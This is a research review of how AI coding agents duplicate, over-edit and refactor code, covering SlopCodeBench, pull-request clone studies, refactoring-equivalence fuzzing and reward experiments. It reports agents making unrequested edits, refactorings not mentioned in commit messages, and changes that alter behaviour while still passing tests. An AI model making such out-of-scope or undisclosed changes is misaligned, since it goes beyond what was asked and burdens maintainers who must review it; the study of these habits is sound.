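The agents in RepoReuse worked inside libraries that people had designed. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote whole programs from scratch and then extended them, so any awkward structure was their own doing. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote before, but no record of its earlier reasoning. Hidden tests check only the program's external behavior. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add more programming languages, searches by code structure, and automatic corrections. These are much easier to add if the first version kept its Python-specific parts separate.

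None of the 15 models passed every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests in 14.8% of stages. Whether or not the tests passed, the researchers measured what they call verbosity:

```
verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or repeat other code / all lines of code
```

The researchers wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, such as intermediate variables used only once. They then scored code by the share of lines that match a rule or repeat other code, counting lines that do both only once. Agents averaged 0.44, against 0.19 for 473 open-source Python projects, and only 18 of those projects scored above the agents' average. Between the first stage and the last, the duplicated portion of the agents' code grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

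A program by Claude Opus 4.7 illustrates the growth in duplication. The first version read its command-line options with `argparse`, a standard Python module. By the eighth stage, the agent had removed `argparse` and was handling seven options by hand, each with one branch for the form `--name value` and another for `--name=value`. All seven pairs followed the same template, but the agent never moved it into a shared function. The program's main function had grown from 38 lines to 240.

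However, verbosity counts wasteful patterns as well as duplication, and at least for GPT-5.5, wasteful patterns make up most of it. Snorkel AI, which funded the research, reports the two components separately on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard. For GPT-5.5, 24.9% of lines matched a wasteful pattern and 4.7% were clones. Even if the number of cloned lines doubled, they would be a small share of the program.

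The comparison with human projects also calls for some caution. Orlanski and colleagues based their rules partly on verbose code they had observed and on social media complaints about it, so the rules may fit agents' habits better than people's. The human projects had also been through years of maintenance, while the agents worked alone from a prompt that asked them only to solve the problem. A fairer test would have people write the same 36 programs under the same conditions. The evidence that duplication grows as agents extend their programs comes from comparing each agent's later code with its own earlier code, so it doesn't depend on the human projects.

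Earlier models had a cruder problem with repetition. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Code Copycat Conundrum*, studied 19 models from 2023 and early 2024 and looked for repetition within a single answer. One of their measures is the percentage of lines that are not unique:

```
repeated lines = 100 × (1 − number of different lines / number of lines)
```

The score is the percentage of lines in an answer that repeat an earlier line, so a ten-line answer in which one line appears four times scores 30. On two collections of short Python problems, human solutions scored 0.5, while the models' scores ranged from 1.3 for WizardCoder to 35.7 for a version of CodeLlama.

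Most of this repetition came from models that did not stop writing. Of 10,399 repetitive answers, 89.9% ran past the length limit, often because the model had written the same function or test over and over. The experiments may have encouraged these loops by always selecting the most probable next token. A reviewer would notice this kind of failure at a glance. The rewritten seaborn code is harder to recognise because it works and each line has a purpose. The high scores of these older models are therefore weak evidence of how often current agents duplicate a project's code.

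### Duplication in real pull requests

Huang and colleagues looked for duplicated functions in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building AI agents. The pull requests, some by coding agents and others by people, come from a large public collection called AIDev. The agents' pull requests in AIDev's curated subset date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), so the agents are well over a year old.

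Because they expected type 4 clones, which share little text, Huang and colleagues compared functions by meaning. A model called CodeSage-Large turns each function into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to functions that do similar things. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then measures how alike the functions are, with 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For each pull request P, the Max Redundancy Score is

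```
MRS(P) = max over new functions f of [ max over existing functions g of cos(v(f), v(g)) ]
```

where v(f) is the vector for f. In other words, each new function receives the score of its closest match among the functions already in the project, and the pull request receives the highest of those scores. If it adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, its score is 0.9. A separate tool first removes functions that the contributor had only moved or renamed. Huang and colleagues chose the maximum because one badly duplicated function can cause trouble even if everything else in the pull request is original.

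The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a statistically significant difference. The agents' average was almost twice as high, but this doesn't mean that they duplicate code twice as often.

The groups' scores are hard to compare because each score is a maximum, which tends to rise with the number of new functions. Suppose that every new function, whoever writes it, has an independent 10% chance of closely resembling an existing one. A pull request with one new function then has a 10% chance of a high score, and one with five has a 41% chance. Huang and colleagues don't report how many functions each group added.

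They also don't explain how they scored pull requests that added no functions. The averages are surprisingly low for similarity to the closest match in an entire project, so many of these pull requests may have counted as zero. If so, the gap could arise because more of the agents' pull requests add functions, without any difference in duplication. In an invented example, 41% of the agents' pull requests and 22% of the people's add a function, each of those scores 0.7, and the rest score 0. The averages are then 0.287 and 0.154, almost exactly the reported figures. Comparing pull requests with equal numbers of new functions would show whether something like this happened.

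Similar vectors are also an imperfect sign of duplication. Two functions that send different requests to the same web service may have similar vectors, and so may two tests, even if a project needs both. Huang and colleagues set no similarity threshold for counting a pair as a duplicate, and the only manual check they describe covered ten results from the tool that detects moved and renamed functions. They therefore give no estimate of how many pull requests contained a real duplicate. They also studied only one project, which they chose because it had the most pull requests in the collection.

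Their line counts cover a wider sample of 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, in which agents' changes added an average of 23.8 lines of code and people's added 23.0. If agents do duplicate more, it hardly shows in the amount of code they add, so a limit on the size of pull requests would do little to stop the duplicates. The line counts and the crewAI result come from different sets of pull requests, though, so they don't establish that crewAI's agents wrote patches of ordinary length.

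Searches for textual copies have not clearly shown that agents duplicate more code than people do. Uchoa, Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on Code Clone Lifecycles in Pull Requests*, ran a clone detector on 7,851 merged pull requests by agents in 518 projects. It found new clones of at least six lines in 497 of them, or about 6%. Of the 214 clones the researchers confirmed by hand, 29% were exact copies, 25% had different names or constants, and 46% had altered statements. This mix resembled earlier findings for human code, with a somewhat larger share of renamed copies.

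So agents do sometimes copy text, though Huang and colleagues had expected mainly people to do this. But Uchoa and colleagues left out type 4 clones and didn't run the same search on human pull requests, so we can't tell whether 6% is high. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) tracked projects after they adopted the AI code editor Cursor. It found a 7% relative rise in the density of duplicated lines, which was not statistically significant. The tool it used to detect duplicates usually ignores repeats shorter than ten statements or 100 tokens.

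The most direct contrary evidence comes from *An Empirical Study of Code Clone Genealogies in Human–AI Collaborative Development* (Sousa, Uchoa and colleagues, 2026). The study covered six projects in which agents and people had merged similar numbers of pull requests, 989 in total, and traced the history of 350 textual clones. Of these, 300 came from people's pull requests and 50 from agents'.

The method makes that split hard to trust. Sousa and colleagues compared versions of each project at successive merged pull requests and attributed each clone to the first one in which it appeared. A clone older than all of these versions would therefore be attributed to whoever made the first pull request in the series. The results by project suggest this happened. The study attributes 287 of 300 clones to people in five of the projects, but 37 of 50 to agents in the sixth, a Python notebook called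 marimo. Such lopsided results would be strange if they reflected how people and agents write code, but they would be expected if a single early pull request in each project was blamed for clones that already existed.

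## Do models tidy existing code, and do they do it well?

Maintainers complain that models leave old code untidied, and also that their refactorings are cosmetic, unrequested or wrong. Agents' pull requests contain a good deal of refactoring, and the evidence that models refactor too little comes mainly from trends across the software industry, which can't establish that AI is the cause. The evidence that they refactor badly is stronger. In one experiment, an agent left to its own judgment mostly renamed things. In real projects, agents' refactorings usually don't change quality measures, and in a test of older models, about a quarter of refactorings changed the program's behavior.

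### Moved, copied and neglected code

The best-known figures come from GitClear, which sells analytics on programmers' work. In 2026, it and GitKraken, a developer tools company, analysed 623 million code changes made since 2023. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), moved code fell by 70%, updates and deletions of code untouched for more than a year fell by 74%, and duplicated code rose by 81%. Calls to other functions in new commits fell by 35%.

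A moved line is one that a commit removes from one place and adds, unchanged, in another. A diff shows only a deletion and an addition, so the counting program has to match them up. Programmers move lines when they pull repeated logic into a shared function, which is why GitClear treats moves as a sign of reuse. It counts runs of at least five meaningful lines as duplicated if they repeat other lines. If somebody cut ten lines out of the calendar program's importer and pasted them into a shared file, the lines would count as moved, but if the original stayed in the importer, they would count as duplicated. The agent's second date parser, a type 4 clone, probably wouldn't be counted as duplicated.

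The share of changes that are moved code can fall even when people tidy as much as before. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* gives the results of an earlier analysis as shares: moved code went from 25% of changes in 2021 to under 10% in 2025, while copied code went from 8% to 18%. If a team that moves 25 of every 100 lines it changes starts writing more new code, and now moves 25 of every 250, the share drops to 10% although the team moves as many lines as before. This could also explain the 70% fall, if it is also a fall in share. The figure for old code has a similar weakness, since a project less than a year old has no year-old code to update.

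*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) found that in 120 TypeScript projects, 0.6% of commits, each moving at least a hundred lines, accounted for two thirds of the lines moved between files. A count of moved lines therefore mostly reflects occasional large reorganisations and is a poor measure of whether programmers clean up as they go.

Even if tidying has declined, the trend alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Changes in GitClear's customers, in staffing or in the kinds of project people start could have the same effect. The 2026 data also begin after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so 2023 is an imperfect baseline for coding before AI. GitClear also has a commercial interest, since it offers to produce similar data for individual development teams.

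GitClear's own comparison of developers also leaves the cause unclear. Heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much lasting code as non-users, and 9 times as much churn, which GitClear (2024) defines as lines reverted or updated within two weeks. GitClear attributes the productivity gap to the kind of people who use AI most. The study that followed projects after they adopted Cursor comes closer to isolating the effect of a tool, and it found no clear rise in duplication. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev that the growth in duplication had slowed.

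### What agents do when they refactor

Agents often refactor code. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 agent commits that changed Java code, drawn from 1,613 projects. Its detection tool compares the structure of the code before and after a commit and recognises 103 kinds of refactoring. It found at least one in 5,789 commits, or 39%. The paper also cites Watanabe's study of Claude Code, in which 24.9% of the agent's pull requests involved refactoring, compared with 14.9% of the human ones.

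Agents often refactor code without mentioning it in the commit message. Horikawa and colleagues searched the messages for words associated with refactoring, including words as broad as "add", "fix" and "change". Even so, 1,882 of the commits with refactorings matched none of the words. Those commits contained 18,801 refactorings, about ten per commit and 37% of all the refactorings found. A maintainer may open what looks like a feature and find renamed variables throughout. Unless the new code needed the reorganisation, this is over-editing in the same sense as rewriting a function during a bug fix.

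In the commits that did match, agents' mix of refactorings was close to what an earlier study had found for people. About 28% of the agents' refactorings stayed inside a block of code, compared with 24% of the human ones. Agents renamed local variables more often (7.6% of refactorings against 3.3%), but the shares that changed both a function's interface and its contents were nearly equal, at 20.0% and 20.7%. It is therefore an exaggeration to say that agents merely rename things, at least in real pull requests, where a person may have asked for a specific change. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other projects and OpenAI's Codex wrote 94% of the agents' pull requests.

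Agents and human developers differ much more in why they refactor. Duplication was the main motive for only 1.1% of the agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% in earlier research on Microsoft developers. The true gap may be smaller, because GPT-4.1-mini assigned each of the agents' commits a single motive and often defaulted to "maintainability", which could include removing duplicates. Still, such a low figure suggests that agents seldom set out to merge copies, which fits their tendency to reimplement existing functions.

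An agent working without any human direction does lean heavily on renaming. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, asked an agent to make 24,620 programming-contest solutions easier to maintain. It did each one twice, once on its own judgment and once with a tool from the company CodeScene that lists code smells, which are patterns such as overlong functions that often indicate poor design. These are the results for two of the three languages:

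| | Java, own judgment | Java, with tool | Python, own judgment | Python, with tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refactorings made | 172,485 | 77,152 | 70,826 | 39,281 |
| Share that renamed a variable | 41% | 16% | 57% | 36% |
| Share that extracted a function | 6% | 45% | 5% | 24% |
| Files that still passed their tests | 77.2% | 68.6% | 82.4% | 78.7% |
| Files that passed and scored better | 33.6% | 54.8% | 34.4% | 60.3% |

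In Java, the agent made more than twice as many refactorings on its own judgment as it did with the tool, yet improved far fewer files. Many of those edits would have taken up a reviewer's time for little gain. The agent did more structural work with the tool, so it seems to rename by default, not because it can't do more. In 955 Java files, it removed duplication with the tool but left some behind without it, while the reverse happened in 148.

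The structural work caused more programs to fail their tests, and the agent often split a long function into pieces that had to pass one another a long list of values. In the Java files, the number of functions with too many arguments rose from 1,080 to 4,825. Borg works at CodeScene, and the study defined improvement by the company's own score, which was also the score the agent was working towards. The agent used a small open-weight model and couldn't see the tests. A stronger agent that could run them would presumably break fewer programs.

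### A larger diff with the same duplicate

Extracting a function sounds like the remedy for duplication, but it removes a copy only if the copies end up sharing the result. Here is a shortened version of the calendar program's second date parser:

```python
def parse_due_date(text):
    for fmt in FORMATS:
        try:
            return datetime.strptime(text, fmt).date()
        except ValueError:
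            pass
    raise ValueError(text)
```

An agent asked to clean it up might produce this:

```python
def parse_due_date(date_string):
    for date_format in FORMATS:
        parsed_date = try_format(date_string, date_format)
        if parsed_date is not None:
            return parsed_date
    raise ValueError(date_string)

def try_format(date_string, date_format):
    try:
        return datetime.strptime(date_string, date_format).date()
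    except ValueError:
        return None
```

The names are clearer and each function is simpler. The diff removes all seven original lines and adds thirteen, two of them blank, so a reviewer has twenty changed lines to check. The program behaves as before and still has two date parsers. Deleting `parse_due_date` and calling `read_date` instead would have changed about a dozen lines and left the program shorter.

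### Quality before and after

Horikawa and colleagues also counted code smells before and after each commit whose message suggested refactoring. The median commit left the count unchanged, but the average count fell because a few commits removed a great many smells. When agents changed both a function's interface and its contents, the class they were editing typically shrank by about 15 lines. The researchers didn't count lines across the whole project, so some of those lines may have moved to other classes.

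People's refactorings also do poorly on this measure. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of 23 projects, from before coding agents existed, in which fewer than 10% of refactorings removed a code smell and more than 30% introduced one. So an unchanged smell count doesn't show that agents do worse than people.

*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examined 438 agent-written pull requests that were meant only to refactor. The study applied a classifier, trained to recognise improvements in code, to 747 of the commits. On average across five qualities, the classifier detected an improvement in 22.5% of commits. It detected better maintainability in 14.9% and better modularity, which is how cleanly a program divides into separate parts, in 9.5%.

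The classifier puts "worse" and "unchanged" in the same category, so the remaining commits did not necessarily make the code worse. Two of the researchers read 100 of them and found many renames and small type changes that might help a reader but were too slight for the classifier to detect. Commits that improved maintainability often reduced the amount of code. Automatic style and error checks were less favourable. In 24% of the files, agents added more warnings than they removed, though most concerned minor matters such as long lines. Maintainers merged 73.5% of the pull requests. The study had no human comparison group, and Codex wrote most of the pull requests in this study too.

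### Refactorings that change behaviour

A refactoring that changes what the program does is worse than one that achieves nothing. For example, an agent might shorten `if count is None` to `if not count`. The new version looks tidier, but it treats a count of zero as missing, and tests that never use zero will still pass.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, tested whether models changed the behaviour of code they refactored by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. They took 364 Python problems with working solutions from three public collections and asked six models either to make each solution faster or to simplify it by removing redundancy. The prompts told the models to return the code unchanged if they couldn't improve it safely. A fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs,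 then produced 2,000 inputs for each single function and 1,000 for each longer program. They counted a refactoring as a change in behaviour if the two versions gave different results for even one input.

They discarded the 830 of 4,368 refactorings that timed out or failed to compile. Of the remaining 3,538, 26% (933) changed the program's behaviour. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Mistral's Codestral, and was higher for the longer programs (32%) than for the two sets of short functions (22% and 25%). Simplifying was no safer than optimising, although it usually calls for smaller edits.

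The problems' own tests missed 202 of the 933 changes, or about 22%, so roughly 6% of all the refactorings changed the program's behaviour and still passed every test. One of the collections has only three tests per problem, so a well-tested project might catch more. But the collection with the most tests, about 21 per problem, missed slightly more than the others, perhaps because many of its tests run the same parts of the code.

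These rates are a poor estimate for current agents. All six models are old, and each had one attempt and no way to run its code. A single mismatch is enough to be counted, so the count may also include differences on inputs that hardly anyone would use. The finding about tests is less likely to become outdated, because it depends on what the tests cover and not on which model wrote the code.

### How long agents' functions last

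In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb tracked functions and classes introduced in pull requests. Among those later removed, the median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. We might expect such early removal if agents' additions were often unnecessary.

The 3-day median covers only code that was later removed, so it doesn't measure how long the rest lasts. Agents introduced 7,338 functions and classes, and 7.33% of them were later removed, compared with 4.10% of the 8,089 that people introduced. More than 90% of the agents' functions and classes were still there when the data ended.

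The period of observation may also have shortened the agents' median. Codex, which wrote about 65% of the agents' pull requests in the collection, came out in mid-May 2025, and the collection ends in July. If Pham and Ghaleb looked for removals only in the pull requests they had collected, the longest life they could record was about eleven weeks for a function by Codex, compared with more than five months for one that a person wrote in January.

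Some of the removals may be renames. Pham and Ghaleb searched the diffs for the text patterns that begin a function or class, so a renamed function appears as one deletion and one addition. Gurov measured the effect of a similar error on single lines, whose median life fell from 3.0 years to 1.3 when he counted moved and rewritten lines as dead.

Quick removals can have innocent causes too. Pham and Ghaleb suggest that agents work more on documentation and tests, which change quickly. In one of their examples, a documentation change to Microsoft's Azure tools for Python added a function that was removed two days later. A developer who uses an agent may also submit a rough version and replace it the same week. Or somebody may have noticed that a function was unnecessary and deleted it. Maintainers want that kind of tidying, but a reviewer had already spent time on the function.

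*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a more careful comparison, doesn't support the idea that agents' code is disposable, because none of its analyses found that agents' code was changed sooner than people's. It tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025, including lines that nobody had changed by then, and compared agents' code with people's code in the same projects. When each pull request counted equally, later commits changed agents' lines at 0.83 times the rate of people's. The difference was not statistically significant when each line counted equally, which let a few very large pull requests dominate the result.

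However, code that survives unchanged isn't necessarily good. Programmers also leave code alone when they don't understand it or have forgotten it exists, so a second date parser could go untouched for years.

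## Why do models write this way?

Several causes probably combine, and some are much better supported than others. Agents miss existing functions partly because they stop reading the project, but they also rewrite functions they have just read. Debugging leftovers account for very little of the unneeded code in successful patches. If training rewards only passing tests, nothing discourages the extra code, but the only direct experiment on this used a small model.

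### Agents read less of the project over time

An agent can't deliberately call a function it has never come across, so Ma and colleagues also recorded which library functions the agents read in their reuse experiment. They counted a function as read if the agent opened at least one line of its code during the current task. In the first task of a chain, agents read 83.6% of the library functions that the reference solution calls. By the fifth, they read 35.4%, and the share fell by at least 38 percentage points for every combination of model and harness.

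Reuse of library functions fell much less than reading did, only to about 61%, which means that in the fifth task agents called at least a quarter of the listed functions without opening them. Ma and colleagues suspect that the agents find these calls in their own earlier files. In the calendar program, for example, an agent might have written a reminder feature that calls `read_date`. In a later session it can see that call and repeat it without opening the file that contains `read_date`.

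Reading more doesn't guarantee more reuse. GPT-5.6 Terra read an average of 1,150 lines per task in mini-SWE-agent and 479 in OpenCode, but its reuse of library functions was almost the same in both.

Some evidence suggests that agents reuse more code when they read more of it. When Ma and colleagues withheld the usual list of the agent's earlier functions from Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode, the agent looked at about twice as many files. It read 55.5% of the relevant library functions instead of 35.1%, and reused 58.9% instead of 50.5%. The agent seems to have searched less when it had the list, so the benchmark may cause part of the decline in reading. It can't be the whole cause, because the share of relevant functions the agent read also fell without the list, from 77.0% in the first task to 46.5% in the fifth.

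The harness also matters. Ma and colleagues allowed 120 commands per task in mini-SWE-agent and found that agents tended to use them all exploring and submit nothing, so the researchers added a running count of the commands used. These agents will evidently explore at length if nothing reminds them of the limit, and seeing it approach gives them a reason to begin writing code.

### They also rewrite code they have just read

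Agents neglect their own earlier functions, but not because they haven't read them. In every combination of model and harness, agents read at least 98.9% of the earlier functions that the reference solution calls. Their reuse of these functions still fell by about 15 percentage points between the second task and the fifth.

Ma and colleagues tested whether better information about earlier work would help. They ran Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode on all 75 chains three times, changing only the information in the task description about the agent's previous files. The files themselves stayed in the project each time.

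| Information about earlier work | Own functions reused | Duplicated chains after task 5 | Resolve rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.0% | 89.3% | 30.4% |
| List of functions, with a description of each | 67.8% | 69.3% | 30.4% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 94.7% | 27.7% |

Agents given the full source code did no better than agents given no information, even though the code contains everything they need to call their old functions. They tended to write the same logic again instead of importing it. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents benefit from a short overview of the existing code, and that more detail doesn't help.

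However, the list came with a sentence encouraging the agent to reuse the functions, and the source code did not. All three versions kept the benchmark's general instruction to reuse existing modules, but the extra sentence could account for much of the gap, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. A fourth run, with the full source code and the same sentence, would have separated the two effects.

The list also helped less in later tasks. With it, reuse fell from 82.9% in the second task to 58.9% in the fifth, while the other two versions stayed close to 30%. The list grows by about three functions per task, so useful ones may become harder to find. Later tasks may also fit the earlier functions less well. As the seaborn example showed, an old function can return its results in an awkward form, and the benchmark doesn't let the agent change it. Some of the rewriting is therefore a sensible response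 to the rules, and agents allowed to edit their earlier files might do less of it.

The experiment suggests that access to existing code isn't enough, at least for this model, and that the way the task presents that code makes a large difference. It doesn't show whether the list or the encouragement made the difference, or whether a stronger model would respond the same way.

### Rewards that count only passing tests

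Developers often train models on programming tasks with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on tests, extra code carries no penalty, and an unrequested check may occasionally raise the score by satisfying a hidden test.

Zhu and colleagues tried a reward that also counts the size of the edit. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), on 4,141 programs in which they had planted between one and ten bugs. The model wrote 16 repairs of each program, and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The reward for a repair was

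```
reward = 0.1 − excess    if the repair passes the tests
reward = −0.2            if it fails
```

where the excess is the excess edit distance.

If a repair to the 100-token function replaces the one wrong token and adds five others, it makes six edits and the result is 105 tokens long. Its distance from the broken function is 6/105, or about 0.057. Subtracting 0.01 for the known repair leaves an excess of about 0.047, so the reward is about 0.053. The repair that added 60 tokens of input checks had an excess of about 0.37, so its reward is about −0.27. Although it passes every test, it gets a lower reward than a repair that fails, because any excess above 0.3 brings the reward below −0.2. A reward based on tests alone would be the same for both passing repairs.

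Zhu and colleagues then tested the models on kinds of bugs that had not appeared in training. The model that learned from the full reward made smaller edits, with an average excess of 0.050, against 0.189 for the model that learned from tests alone. It also repaired more of the programs, 78.2% against 73.5%.

So a model trained on tests alone can still tend to make large edits. The comparison doesn't show that this training causes the tendency, because it doesn't include the model before training. In a related experiment with one bug per program, the untrained model had an average excess of 0.089, but the tasks were different, so that figure isn't a valid baseline for the 0.189.

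It is even harder to generalize from this experiment to the most capable commercial models. They are much larger, and the companies that train them don't publish the full details of their rewards, which may include people's ratings, other models' judgments and style rules as well as tests. On the same function benchmark, GPT-5's average excess was about seven times that of Claude Opus 4.6. The gap presumably comes from how their developers built them, but the cause could be the rewards, the training examples or another choice. Test-only rewards are a plausible cause of oversized patches in commercial models, but nobody outside the companies can currently check.

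### Treating a repair as a request for robust code

A model may find the bug and still misjudge how much work the user wants. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models behave as if asked for robust code, when the user only needed the original function to work. They base this mainly on the 530 passing repairs with the largest excess, most of which added input checks or fallbacks.

One function, for instance, had a faulty check that rejected valid numeric text. GPT-5.5 only needed to correct the condition, but it also added code to parse JSON, handle lists and single values, look for infinite numbers and put new labels on a plot. Each addition might be reasonable in a new program that accepts data from strangers, but most of these choices had already been made in the existing function.

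GPT-5.5 also assigned the labels, so Zhu and colleagues tested their reliability. When it labelled all 8,195 passing repairs, it found none of the five kinds of over-editing in 98.3% of those no larger than the known repair. The share with added checks rose steadily as repairs exceeded the known repair by more. Four other models independently labelled a sample and mostly agreed about which repairs contained added checks.

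The overall share of repairs with added checks, 64%, depends heavily on one model. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs, and about 81% of its repairs had added checks, compared with 53% for the other four models together. Those four more often solved the task again from scratch, which happened in about 70% of their oversized repairs. A preference for robust code fits the added checks well, but it is a weaker explanation for rewriting a calculation that already worked.

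The kinds of bugs that led to the largest edits offer some further support. Off-by-one errors in slices, which select part of a list, had the highest average excess of any kind of bug, at 0.353. They were also among the easiest to repair, with an 87.4% success rate, so difficulty doesn't explain the long patches. Zhu and colleagues think a wrong index can look like a sign of a deeper problem, such as a function that doesn't check whether a list is long enough. Few functions in the benchmark have this bug, but errors in list positions and comparisons also led to large edits.

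This evidence shows that models add checks, but not why. The wording of the request matters, because asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess by about a third. So the models could often make a smaller edit but hadn't interpreted the request as asking for one. But the same instruction might also work on a model that overwrites for some other reason, and about two thirds of the excess remained. This explanation is also compatible with test-only rewards, which don't penalize unnecessary checks and so give a model little incentive to learn when to leave them out.

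### Debugging leftovers

Unneeded code could also be left over from an agent's search for the bug. An agent investigating the calendar crash might log every date it reads and try out a check for empty ones. If it then found the real cause but didn't remove the logging and the check, both would end up in the pull request.

Goel and colleagues expected to find a good deal of this. Before their main experiments, they registered the prediction that at least 40% of unneeded edits would come from debugging, and said that they would turn to other causes if the share was below 15%. They traced each block of a finished patch to the last step in which the agent had written or deleted any of its lines. GPT-6.1 Sol then judged the purpose of most of these steps from the issue, the agent's actions and its commentary. These are the results for code on SWE-bench Verified:

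| Purpose of the step | Code blocks written | Unneeded blocks | Share of its blocks that were unneeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the fix | 13,114 | 3,315 | 25% |
| Revising the fix | 1,512 | 438 | 29% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 302 | 120 | 40% |
| Undoing earlier changes | 150 | 79 | 53% |
| Reproducing the bug | 109 | 33 | 30% |

Steps that wrote the fix produced 83% of the unneeded code, close to their share of all the code (about 86%). Blocks from hypothesis testing were more likely to be unneeded, but very few of them remained in the final patch. In total, debugging accounted for 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks, or 3.9%.

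The result for the registered prediction was less clear, because the prediction covered tests as well as code. Counting both, 25.7% of the unneeded edits came from debugging, which is between the two thresholds. But 4,676 of those 4,898 debugging edits were in test files, and agents wrote them before the fix to guard against the bug coming back. A maintainer might want such tests and would be unlikely to call them leftovers. Goel and colleagues decided to analyse code separately after a pilot showed that most extra edits were tests. That change is reasonable, but their conclusion depends on it.

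The tracing method is also somewhat biased toward this conclusion. If an agent adds a debugging line and later changes another line in the same block while writing the fix, the method counts the whole block as part of the fix. No person checked the labels, though a second model agreed in 89% of cases about whether a step was debugging. The true share could still be well above 3.9% without changing the conclusion. Even if every revision of a fix counted as debugging, the share would rise only to 14.8%.

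Most of the unneeded code was also written early. In 3,031 patches, the agent kept editing after its own tests first passed, but those later edits increased the number of code blocks by only about 2%. Polishing a finished fix therefore does not explain most of the excess. Forgotten experiments may still be common in failed attempts.

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compares patches from 28 repair systems and links larger patches to designs that revise the code repeatedly and give the model a lot of surrounding context. In Goel's data, however, only 11% of the unneeded code came from revisions. Both results can hold, because Luo and colleagues measured the size and complexity of patches from many systems, while Goel and colleagues asked which parts of a patch a single system could have left out.

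### Copying the code nearby

An agent may also write redundant code because the project already contains code like it. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly existing code influences agents. They built a small web application for managing tasks and asked four agents to add an endpoint, an address from which other programs can request data. The agents had to make six choices, such as whether to return a task's ID as a number or as text, and the tests accepted either option for each.

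With no other endpoints to copy, the agents chose the same option in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing endpoints used the opposite option, the agents chose that one instead, also in 359 of 360 runs.

The second result probably overstates how readily agents imitate, because the instructions told them to follow the conventions of the existing code. But the researchers found a similar pattern in four open-source projects where the task didn't say which approach to use. For error handling, all 945 solutions that passed the tests and could be classified used the same method as the existing code for the same kind of data. Agents also wrapped a response in an outer layer in 148 of 210 runs when the nearby code did so, and never when it didn't.

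Code had far more influence when it was closely related to what the agent was asked to do. In the small application, three examples in the files that dealt with tasks led agents to adopt an option in 347 of 360 runs, compared with 13 of 360 when the examples were in the files that dealt with projects. In 45 runs that tested the format of IDs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed the task files, even though it had the project files in view and discussed the conflict in 22 of the runs.

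This suggests one way a second date parser could get written. The calendar program's importer handles dates in its own way, while `read_date` is in another part of the program. An agent that imitates the importer may write more code like it, even if it has seen `read_date`. A project full of near-copies would then tend to gain more of them, as in the SlopCodeBench program whose seven command-line options all repeated one template.

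But the experiments measured which style an agent chose, not whether it called an existing function or wrote its own. Imitation can also prevent duplication. If the importer already called `read_date` in several places, an agent that copied its surroundings would probably call it too, just as the agents in RepoReuse called library functions that they hadn't opened. So whether imitation increases duplication overall probably depends on the project.

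### Model size, reasoning and the contributor

Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably reduces over-editing, which suggests that it isn't just a lack of ability. Zhu, Lim and Kan tested Qwen2.5-Coder in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger versions generally repaired more functions, but the average excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The smallest versions repaired too few functions for their averages to be informative.

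The effect of reasoning varies from model to model:

| Model | Average excess with reasoning | With reasoning off or at its minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.114 | 0.151 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.060 | 0.079 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.145 | 0.129 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.395 | 0.327 |

A model may repair different functions with reasoning than without it, so Zhu and colleagues also compared functions that a model had repaired both ways. Reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most of the models, but increased it for Claude Opus 4.7. With GPT-5.5, reasoning left the size of the edits unchanged but made the code more complicated, with more branches and nesting. A model can use longer reasoning to find the smallest repair or to think of more cases to guard against.

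A contributor can still cut down the model's patch before a maintainer sees it. Somebody who knows the calendar program would probably replace the second date parser with a call to `read_date`. A newcomer who read the diff could ask why it leaves out past events, but would be less likely to notice the duplicate parser without knowing that the original exists. A contributor who submits the agent's output unedited leaves both problems for the maintainer to catch. The benchmarks don't include a contributor who edits the patch, and you can rarely tell from a pull request whether its author changed the agent's code or even read it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the excess code in real projects a careful contributor would have removed.

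## Why is extra code hard to review?

Extra code takes effort to review because a reviewer has to understand it before deciding that the project can do without it. Duplicates are even harder to catch, since the original function is usually outside the diff. At one large company, AI-written changes drew nearly twice as many merge-blocking objections as other changes, though they were also much larger. Open-source maintainers often close agents' pull requests without giving a reason, so nobody knows how many they reject for being too long.

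### Working out what each line does

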